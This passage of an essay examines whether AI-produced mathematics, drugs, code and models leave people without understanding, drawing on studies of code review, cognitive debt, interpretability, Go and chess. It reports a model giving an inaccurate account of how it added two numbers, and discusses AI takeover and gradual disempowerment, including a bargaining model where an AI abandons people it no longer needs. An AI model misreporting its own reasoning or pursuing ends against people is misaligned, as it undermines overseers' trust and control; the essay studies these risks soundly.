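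In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Max Weinreich (2026) argues that mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it, and that close reading is no substitute. He asks his colleagues whether they know best the papers they have refereed or the ones they have written. He also doubts that many people will want to spend their careers checking large numbers of AI-generated papers. Even Terence Tao's explanation of an AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials, was by his own account a report of thoughts he got from an AI.

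Taken literally, Weinreich's claim is too strong. Students have always learned theorems they did not discover, and specialists understood the quasi-Riemann proof without having written it. But two of those specialists had developed some of its methods themselves. They could understand a machine's proof quickly because they had spent years producing their own. If AI takes over most of that work, the next generation may have fewer people who can recognise what is new in a proof, and the backlog will grow even if the machines produce no more than they do now.

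### Control without understanding

Other sciences have nothing like Lean. Duede and the sociologist James Evans have argued more generally that AI can give scientists control over nature without understanding. In 2020, for example, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules, labeled by whether they stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They then used it to rank thousands of other compounds, and it identified one that companies had once studied as a treatment for diabetes. The compound, which they named halicin, killed several dangerous bacteria in the laboratory and cleared infections in mice.

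The network's output did not explain why it selected halicin. The researchers later did experiments suggesting that halicin disrupts the flow of charged particles across the bacterium's inner membrane, a flow the cell needs to make energy. As with many older drugs, they knew that halicin worked before they had evidence of how. They looked for the mechanism because they had only a few promising compounds and thought it was worth investigating. A laboratory with a thousand promising compounds might test them all on mice but explain very few of them.

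An unexplained drug is also riskier than an unexplained proof. If Lean accepts a proof about all whole numbers, the result has no exceptions. A clinical trial shows only that a drug worked for the people in the trial, at those doses and over that period. Doctors use what they know about how a drug works to guess which other patients it might harm and which other medicines might interfere with it. Mathematics may be the field where people can most safely accept results they do not understand, so the Riemann proof is not a reason to trust unexplained results in chemistry or medicine.

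Weather forecasting shows that using predictions nobody can fully explain need not mean losing existing knowledge. Several AI systems now predict the weather by finding patterns in decades of past records, and they often do better than models that calculate the movement of air from the laws of physics. Meteorologists still know those laws and can use them to examine a strange forecast. They could lose that ability if weather services stopped maintaining the physics models and hiring people who can work with them.

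Nobody has counted how many scientific results lack an explanation, so the broadest evidence is indirect. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and Evans used a language model to identify AI-assisted papers among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and began leading research projects more than a year earlier. But AI-assisted papers covered a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics, and the scientists engaged with each other's work 22 per cent less.

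Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards questions that already have plenty of data. The study cannot prove that AI caused the narrowing, since ambitious scientists may both adopt new tools early and crowd into fashionable subjects. It also mostly covers older kinds of AI, which people used to analyse data, rather than systems that can carry out a whole project. A narrower range of topics is not in itself a loss of understanding, because scientists who concentrate on fewer questions might understand them better.

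The fall in engagement is more worrying than the narrower range of topics. Mathematicians unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof by working on it alongside one another, and biologists explain surprising results by repeating, criticising and extending each other's work. If AI lets each scientist publish three papers in the time one used to take, scientists may have less time to read each other's papers.

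## Who understands the software and AI systems now in use?

A programmer can read every line of a program and still not know how to change it safely. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur explained why in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He thought programmers' most important product is their own understanding of the problem and how the program solves it, which he called a theory. Programmers who have the theory can say what each part is for, why they wrote it that way and where a new feature would fit. Much of this never gets into the code or the manual, so it is partly tacit knowledge.

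On this view, a program is alive as long as a team that has its theory looks after it, and it dies when the team breaks up. Naur accepted that a dead program may keep running and producing useful results. People find out that it is dead when they ask for a change and nobody can make it intelligently.

His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can carry out. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. The second group had the code, detailed notes on the design and advice from the first group. Even so, it several times proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, and each time the first group immediately saw a simple change that used the structure instead. Other programmers later took over without the first group's help. About ten years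 on, a member of the first group learned that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it useless.

That verdict comes from the compiler's designers, who may have judged strictly. But the second group inherited better documentation than most programmers get, so the case is good evidence that records are not enough. Naur's further conclusion, that nobody can revive a dead program from its documentation alone, is too strong. By 2020, hobbyists had reconstructed readable code for the 1996 video game Super Mario 64 from the machine instructions on the cartridge, and others had adapted it to run on personal computers.

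### Code that people did not write

It is no longer safe to assume, as Naur could, that whoever produced a program understood it, at least at first. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic was adding to its products and systems, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google said in April that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from 25 per cent in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The companies may count differently, and both sell AI that writes code.

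Anthropic's typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But an engineer responsible for eight times as much code has far less time to understand each part of it.

Engineers can still learn about code by reviewing it. On GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, a pull request is a proposed change that other people can comment on before it becomes part of the program. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them. Some projects, however, review very little of anyone's work. In projects with pull requests from both people and agents, 29 per cent of the agents' pull requests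 had no review, compared with 35 per cent of the people's.

Their figures also imply that a human took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests in these projects and 31 per cent of the human ones. But about a quarter of the reviewers' comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failed test, compared with under 2 per cent of comments on human work.

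People may have become more careful since. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agents' pull requests that programmers accepted had no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen close to the level for human work, about 14 per cent. However, in 40 per cent of cases, the only person who looked at an agent's work was the one who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if that person counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

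Companies' private records suggest that people are putting more effort into review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined 718 firms and found that after the firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the code needed revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Managers see the extra review as a bottleneck, but it also suggests that people are reading the code.

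Engineers may not be able to keep up their understanding of code as AI agents write more of it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers. In it, 47 per cent said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written, and only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in finding a problem. Confidence is also a poor measure of understanding, as the studies of zips and can openers showed.

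### What is cognitive debt?

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing rough code to borrowing money, because it saves time at first but creates extra work later. Programmers now call the poor state of such code technical debt. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. A similar term, "comprehension debt," refers to the gap between the code people can produce with AI and the code they understand. Storey acknowledges that programmers have always worked with an incomplete understanding of complex systems. But people who write code themselves, even badly, learn at least partly how it works, and people who accept code from AI may not.

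Two experiments published in 2026 measured this in individuals. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional programmers write one short program alone and another with an AI chatbot. Both programs had to pass the same kind of tests. The researchers then planted faults in both programs, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find the faults.

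| Program | Faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 33 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 42 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87 seconds |

So people understood the code they had made with AI less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than a stranger's. Some of the difference was due to memory. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59 per cent of the faults they found in their own programs and 34 per cent of those they found in the AI-assisted ones.

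With the AI chatbot, participants spent about ten minutes less on programming and only 30 seconds more searching for faults. But they missed more faults, which could be expensive in real software. The programs were tiny and the chatbot ran on a fairly small model, so the results are a weak guide to large systems that agents have built over several months.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computing students build a web game based on noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited the code for them. The others had a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group made better games but did much worse at recalling what was in their own code and explaining what parts of it were for. The gap did not appear on questions where students saw a piece of code and had to say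 what a change to it would do.

The students then added features without the agent. The agent group did about as well as the others because they started from better games, but did worse once the researchers adjusted for that advantage. Good code can therefore make up for poor understanding, at least in a small program. The agent group recognised that they understood their code less well, but still preferred using the agent.

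Both experiments tested people soon after they had written the code. Neither measured Storey's cognitive debt, which builds up across a whole team over time. Tavantzis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, looked at what working programmers have written about the problem and found that it can go unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests. That matches the premise that people do not notice the loss while the machines run, but the evidence is programmers' accounts of their own work. Cognitive debt is a reasonable name for what researchers have detected in individuals, but its size in real organisations is still unknown.

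### Models that nobody designed in detail

Nobody has ever had a theory, in Naur's sense, of a large AI model. When engineers design a bridge, they work out the load on each beam and choose its thickness accordingly. When they make a large language model, they choose a general structure with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, which start out random. A training program runs the model on a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers understand this procedure very well, but they did not choose the final parameters and cannot tell what the model will do by reading them.

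Researchers therefore study models after training, much as biologists study an organism, in a field called interpretability. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a simplified copy of part of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using "features", patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable idea. They could then trace how features affected each other as the model produced an answer. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. They understood this small part of the model well enough to explain its answer and predict how a change would affect it.

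The researchers also found that a model's description of how it reached an answer can be wrong. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and separately working out the last digit. But when they asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The simplified copy left out some of the model's computation, and a person could need hours to work out how the model answered one short question. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a small model by the standards of its day. Even a complete explanation of one answer would not show how a model will behave in millions of different conversations. Nobody can yet inspect a large model's parameters and rule out a particular kind of bad behaviour in the way that an engineer can calculate that a beam will not buckle under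 a given load.

Companies therefore rely heavily on testing what models do, but this is getting harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming more difficult to measure.

### When AI helps to build AI

People still know how to make AI models, even if they do not understand the result. They know why they chose the data and training methods, and what went wrong when they tried something else. Automated research could erode this knowledge too.

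By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

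People still decide what to research and which results to pursue, but they may be talking to each other less about the details. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers who needed help with their experiments. Attendance has fallen this year as agents have become good at solving such problems, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers probably get their answers sooner, but they also miss conversations in which colleagues would have explained how the systems work. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

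AI can also find explanations that people lacked. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting after another and traced the fault to an obscure debugging option. The engineers learned the cause in about two hours, instead of the two or three days the company would normally have expected. In April, Claude also made more than 800 fixes for one type of error, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. A person who did that work would have learned a great deal about the system, but probably nobody would have done it.

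Agents have also run a research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed all the experiments. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent. But the result did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models. Researchers might have had a better idea why if they had designed the experiments themselves.

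Automated research therefore seems likely to widen the gap, mainly because people would know less about how and why a model was made. The effect could be much larger if AI systems designed their successors without people. Anthropic warns that flaws in the models might then become "more frequent but less understood" with each generation. The company has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful, but this prediction is unflattering.

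### Could AI-written systems be easier to maintain?

Human programmers have left behind a lot of confusing code with hardly any documentation, and many of them have since retired. Even poorly understood AI-written code could be an improvement on this. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but is now about as good, which includes being clear enough for another engineer to build on. The company estimates that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

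Evidence from outside the company is mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab, who found that programmers modify code written by agents less often than code written by people. When they do, they more often correct a fault than adapt the code to a new need. They may leave the rest alone because it works well or because they are reluctant to change it.

AI can also document every part of a program and update the notes whenever the code changes, which people rarely do. Some of the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment said the agent's comments showed them where to add new features. But students whose code contained more comments tended to understand it less well. This was an exploratory finding from 27 people, and wordy comments may simply accompany complicated code, but it suggests that documentation can help people find their way around a program without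 giving them a theory of it.

Tests are more dependable, because a newcomer can change the code and see at once whether something else has broken. Formal verification goes further by proving that a program meets a precise specification in every case, often with a proof assistant. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested eleven compilers on randomly generated programs and found errors in all of them. One was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof, and all the errors they found in it were in the unproved parts. Such proofs used to take experts years to write, but AI can now produce very long ones.

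People who have a clear specification can know what a program does without knowing how it does it. They still have to decide what the specification should say, and change it when their needs change. A proof could have shown the programmers who inherited Naur's compiler that each of their patches worked, but not that the patches were ruining the design. An AI system might cope with the resulting mess well enough, but anyone who had to take over from it would find the work much harder.

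## Could AI help people understand more?

People can learn from machines that outperform them. The best evidence comes from board games, because programs overtook the strongest players years ago and good records of professional games go back decades.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Within about two years, anyone could download a program of similar strength. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined whether professionals then played better. It analysed 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For each human move, a superhuman program called KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two. If KataGo's move gave a 52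 per cent chance and the human's gave 49, the human's move scored 97 out of 100.

The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The typical gain was about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance per move. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains add up to roughly 18 percentage points against an opponent who has not improved.

Professionals also began to experiment earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not already in the records. This move tends to come later as the records grow, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier. These moves also improved, from about 0.6 points worse than other moves before 2016 to about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

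Several findings suggest that players did not achieve all this just by memorising the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the rest improved too. Moves also got better after the twentieth, by which time nearly every game had diverged from all earlier ones, and straight after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would have been little use. Novelty still rose when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, as if they dated from before 2016, so that copied moves would no longer count as new.

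Rote copying therefore cannot explain the whole improvement, but players can adopt a rule of thumb without knowing why it works. For example, AlphaGo and its successors often invaded a corner much earlier than teachers recommended, and a player could start doing the same without knowing the reason. Professionals now choose better moves in unfamiliar positions, which is part of understanding, but Shin and colleagues did not test whether the players can explain those moves.

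### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

A chess experiment came closer to testing that. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched it for ideas that human players lacked. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Gukesh Dommaraju, who won the title a year later.

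AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to another list, v, and that multiplying the two lists together entry by entry and adding up the results measures how strongly the idea is present. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had examined and rejected, and looked for the simplest v for which

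v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step. Such a v measures something that the chosen plan has more of than the alternatives. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

This produced many candidates, some of them already familiar to humans or useful in only one position. The researchers therefore trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each idea and checked whether it then found the right moves in other positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers discarded 27 per cent of the rest because they were not specific enough to AlphaZero's games.

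Each grandmaster tried 12 or 16 puzzles based on the surviving ideas, which nobody described in words. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles and tried the same number of new ones based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

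The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 46 per cent. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles. On the other hand, only AlphaZero's own move counted as correct, and the grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but played another.

The grandmasters' comments are better evidence of understanding than their scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into moving a pawn, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which in one variation made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever as it provokes h6" and explained how White could later attack the pawn. The same player had solved none of the four earlier puzzles about this idea, and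 afterwards solved two of four new ones.

People who already know a field very well can learn new ideas from a superior machine, but those who did had a lot of help from researchers who had picked out the most teachable ideas. The teaching test discarded ideas for several reasons, so it does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding.

### A library of every proof

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thinks people in his field would still have plenty to do if machines proved everything. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) describes a February 2026 essay in which Litt imagines a library, written by superintelligent AI, that contains every possible proof. Human mathematicians could read any volume but never add a new one. Litt expects that they would be thrilled and start work at once,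 because "The job now is to try to understand things." Ted Chiang's human scientists, who decipher the work of metahumans, are in much the same position but are less happy about it.

Litt is right that a proof in a library does not give anyone understanding. But his argument shows only that there would be work left, not that people could do it or that anyone would pay them to. Readers would also need help finding the proofs worth reading. Litt takes his title from a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library that holds every possible book, where the librarians despair of finding one that makes sense. Litt's library would contain no nonsense, but good proofs would still be hard to find in it because most true statements interest nobody.

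The mathematician Steven Strogatz is gloomier than Litt. In a clip played on Science Friday, he predicts that computers will soon be like oracles, producing correct mathematics that people cannot understand. Emily Riehl, another mathematician, replies that an oracle that only sorted true theorems from false ones would not satisfy mathematicians. Both could be right, since dissatisfied mathematicians would have a reason to look for explanations but might be unable to find them. By August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting Litt's view that mathematicians urgently need to adapt.

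### How well do current models explain?

Litt's readers would have an easier time if AI also wrote good explanations. In early 2026, a project called First Proof gave AI systems ten unpublished research problems. According to Howlett, the systems together solved about eight but also produced thousands of pages of garbage, with mistakes hidden in tedious calculations. Proof assistants can now catch such mistakes, but a correct proof may still be hard to read.

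One of the proofs that OpenAI released in October settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are extremely hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impression of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years: "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics." She complained that it named a lot of earlier work without explaining why it was relevant. Tao likewise finds that AI-written mathematics often lacks an overview that would help readers decide whether to continue.

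Klowden and Tao (2026) argue in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell", including whether it makes clear which step is difficult and why the method might work elsewhere. If a system is trained only to produce formally correct proofs, its training doesn't reward it for including any of this. Its proofs may be "odorless", passing every test but giving readers little insight.

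AI proofs may be hard to follow partly because their style is unfamiliar. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), researchers had language models re-prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only what Euclid's system allowed. The models drew on earlier results in a distinctive way, which mathematicians may get used to.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) introduced a test of the quality of correct proofs and found substantial differences between models, which suggests that bad explanations are not inevitable. The test relies on indirect measures, though, because mathematicians disagree about what makes a proof good.

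*An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) argues that translating a formal proof into ordinary language is fairly easy, but explaining it requires a deep understanding of the subject and the audience. It concludes that AI is unlikely to do this well in the foreseeable future. That forecast, made in March 2026, was risky given what AI has done in mathematics since. But the problem is real, because a computer can check a proof much more easily than whether a person has understood it. Klowden and Tao add that AI has few examples to learn from, since published papers leave out most of the failed attempts and hunches behind a proof.

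For now, people are writing some of the explanations themselves. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), four researchers who had proved a special case of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture are preparing a shorter account of the AI-generated proof.

Poor writing is probably the obstacle to learning from AI that better AI is most likely to remove. The chess experiment suggests that developers could score an explanation by how much better a student does on new problems after reading it, using a weaker AI model as the first student. Schut and colleagues warn that what works for a program may not work for a person, so people would still have to test the best explanations.

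### Illusions of understanding

Clear explanations can also mislead people about how much they have learned. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn that scientists who use AI may believe they understand more than they do. According to a summary in the magazine Huxley, people may mistake the AI's knowledge for their own. They may also neglect questions that AI cannot study, or credit AI with objectivity it lacks. Messeri and Crockett fear that a few methods and viewpoints will then dominate science, and that researchers will produce more but understand less.

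Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but the first illusion does occur. For example, the Turkish pupils who practised with a tutoring version of GPT-4 wrongly thought it had improved their exam results.

Better AI could make the illusion of understanding stronger or weaker. If companies train models on users' ratings, they will reward explanations that feel clear, whether or not anyone learns from them. A good tutor instead asks the student to predict what will happen in a new case, then returns to whatever the student got wrong. AI can already do this, and the main difficulty is that many people would rather just be given the answer.

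Better explanations would do less to help with questions that researchers neglect. More capable AI could study a wider range of subjects, but if most laboratories used the same few models, they might all overlook the same things, and somebody would have to notice what was missing.

### When the short version is not enough

An explanation can be easy to follow because it leaves out the difficult part. A popular but mistaken explanation of flight is that air speeds up over the curved top of a wing because it has further to go and must rejoin the air passing underneath. Nothing makes the two streams meet again, and the explanation also implies that aeroplanes cannot fly upside down, though some can.

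A simplification can also be true but insufficient. One idea in the chess experiment was to gain space on the board even if that meant giving up a pawn. In one puzzle, a grandmaster grasped this general plan but overlooked a quiet queen move that AlphaZero used to carry it out. He or she later failed a new puzzle on the same theme.

Better AI should help by giving explanations at several levels of detail and pointing out where the simple one stops being accurate. To know whether they can rely on the simple explanation, readers still have to try it on new cases or ask someone who knows the detailed one.

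A harder limit is that some truths may have no short explanation. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, and some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves. Even very good players can't see a plan behind most of those moves, and there may not be one.

Logic gives a more exact version of this limit. Take a sound formal system, meaning one that proves only true statements, and the sentence "This sentence has no proof in the system shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." A proof that short would make the sentence false, and a sound system can't prove a false sentence, so the sentence is true. The system can prove it by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof, but writing out every check would take far more paper than the universe could hold.

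Yet the last few sentences were enough to explain why it is true, because they used reasoning from outside the system. Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that moving to a stronger system can make some proofs enormously shorter. A theorem with no short proof in one system may therefore still have a short explanation, if somebody finds the right concepts.

Better AI can look for those concepts, but it cannot find a short explanation where none exists. Nobody knows how many important truths lack one. The Riemann hypothesis may have one. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge has admitted his figure of more than 250,000 pages was a joke, and that the written proof runs to about 60,000, which would still take more than three years to read at 50 pages a day. But his colleagues' rewrite of the code is far shorter.

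A group could also divide up an explanation that is too long for one person, if someone could say how the parts fit together. This would not help much with the hundreds of separate cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem.

### Wanting to learn

Even a perfect explanation helps only the people who read it, and AI may make people more or less motivated to learn. After losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol said, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." But he retired three years later, partly because he felt that AI could not be beaten.

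Most players have carried on. Chess.com reached 100 million members in 2022, 25 years after a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Many mathematicians expect to carry on as well. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that even those who thought AI might eventually surpass them at everything thought people would still have reasons to do mathematics.

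But these people chose mathematics because they love it. Klowden and Tao observe that many students turn to AI almost immediately for their coursework. Few people are likely to study a sewage plant's control software for pleasure.

Better AI could make learning quicker and more enjoyable, so some people would do more of it. But it would also make it easier to get by without learning. A Go professional has a strong reason to study with a machine, because the rules forbid using one during a game. An engineer who always has AI at hand has no such reason unless someone provides one.

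## Would it matter if AI kept everything running?

An engineer who always has reliable AI at hand may lose nothing by never learning how her plant works. Whether a whole society would lose anything depends on what happens to the AI. It might stay reliable and keep serving human ends. It might keep running but pursue other ends, or drift away from human ones over time. It might also fail, or someone might cut off access to it. Losing technical understanding would have different consequences in each case.

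Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for people to keep understanding the world even if AI becomes better at science. Understanding is worth having for its own sake. It lets a community foresee, diagnose and correct failures, including failures of the systems it depends on. It also makes collective self-determination possible, because people cannot challenge or change what they do not understand. These are philosophical arguments, and no experiment supports them directly. The second reason matters most if the AI fails, so if the AI stays dependable, the case rests mainly on the other two.

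### If the AI stays dependable

If machines ran hospitals, farms and power stations better than people ever had, and kept doing so for centuries, insisting that people understand these systems might reflect no more than a preference. It would take talented people away from other work and could delay cures until somebody understood them, which would be hard to justify to the parents of a sick child. Anyone who enjoyed science could still study it, much as people now learn Latin or sail wooden boats.

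In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) calculates the value of general-purpose AI that would give everyone on Earth a standard of living considered respectable in a rich country. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. With future gains discounted at 5 per cent a year, the increase would be worth $13.5 quadrillion today. On the same assumptions, a one-year delay would cost about $640 trillion, more than eight times the world's annual output. Russell was explaining why people will find AI so hard to resist, and the figure is a target rather than a forecast. Still, anyone who wants to slow AI down to preserve human understanding has to take costs of this kind into account.

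Heidari and Mohseni reply that their proposal would not hold up treatments. Doctors could use a drug that had passed its trials, labelled as not yet understood, while scientists looked for the explanation. In an emergency, scientists could even do the research without trying to understand the results, but only if the stakes were exceptional, people had decided on it democratically and openly, and scientists gave priority to explaining the results afterwards. Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent on explaining a drug that already works cannot go towards finding another.

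In medicine, waiting for people to understand a discovery would probably cause little delay, because testing takes longer than coming up with ideas. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that a promising molecule proposed by AI may still need a decade of testing, while researchers recruit volunteers and wait for results. Bringing a new drug to market costs roughly $2.6 billion. Scientists could look for an explanation during those years without holding up the drug. The wait would cause much more delay in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check a result within hours.

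Another way to avoid the loss of understanding would be to count AI systems as members of the scientific community, so that the community would understand whatever they understood. Heidari and Mohseni accept that communities decide who belongs to them and have changed their minds before, and that future AI systems might come to answer for their claims as scientists do. But somebody would still have to confirm that the systems were reliable and had suitable aims, without relying entirely on the systems themselves. This reason for preserving human understanding would matter less if people could verify that AI was aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued human ends, but Heidari and Mohseni think the other two reasons would matter as much as before.

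It is debatable whether those two are enough. Even if understanding is valuable in itself, that doesn't settle how many people need it or how much to spend on it. A few thousand enthusiasts might be enough. On self-determination, Heidari and Mohseni compare science to an election. Even if AI could predict the winner with certainty, the prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and choosing.

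The comparison is a good argument for letting people choose their own goals, but a weaker one for requiring them to understand the systems they rely on. Voters already choose between energy policies without being able to run a power station. They need to know the options and what each would do, and a dependable AI could tell them.

A better reply is that people might be unable to tell whether the AI keeping everything running served human ends. The power would stay on whether it did or only seemed to. People would need to keep some technical understanding to know that they could safely lose the rest. They might not need much, because separate AI systems could check each other and anyone can count deaths or power cuts. But systems trained in similar ways may miss the same errors, and a mistake shows up in death rates only after it has killed people.

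### If the AI serves other ends

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even without a sudden leap in AI or an attempt by AI to seize power. They think governments, companies and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because these institutions needed people to work and think. Just as a state that lives on oil revenue can neglect its citizens, a state or company that runs on AI could neglect nearly everyone. Each step would look sensible at the time, since a company that leaves more decisions to good AI will tend to beat one that does not. Kulveit and his colleagues believe this loss of control could be permanent and could even lead to human extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well.

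Losing technical understanding would make people easier to disempower. People who cannot run the economy have less to bargain with, and people who cannot follow economic decisions will be slower to notice when those decisions stop serving them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three kinds of disempowerment that Bales set out in 2024. AI might dominate people, decide humanity's future in their place, or incapacitate them, which means undermining their power to get what they want. A society that had forgotten how its technology worked could be incapacitated even without a hostile AI. However, the same paper suggests that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. On that view, people need only understand whether those things are safe.

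In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a simple model to ask when people could protect themselves by bargaining. Humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and AI makes the human share s times as productive, so people need only 1/s of the resources (a tenth, if s is ten) to be as well off as they were before AI.

The AI, for its part, needs people to have at least some share, x̄, so that they can go on supplying the labour and institutions it uses. Without their help, it can produce only a fraction, θ, of what it otherwise would. An AI that cares nothing for people gains from dealing with them only if the resources left after paying them are worth more to it than θ. So both sides can be better off than they would be without each other only if

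θ < 1 − max(x̄, 1/s)

Suppose s is 10 and x̄ is 0.2. A deal that leaves both sides better off is possible as long as the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without people. If it later learns to manage without them and lose only a tenth, no such deal is possible. The condition depends only on how much the AI needs people, not on how capable it is.

People can also keep their share by threatening to do damage. In this example, once the AI needs nothing from them, they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of its output. If the AI doesn't need them and they can't threaten enough damage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni also finds that when AI systems that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, care for people lasts only while somebody reliably penalises the systems that lack it.

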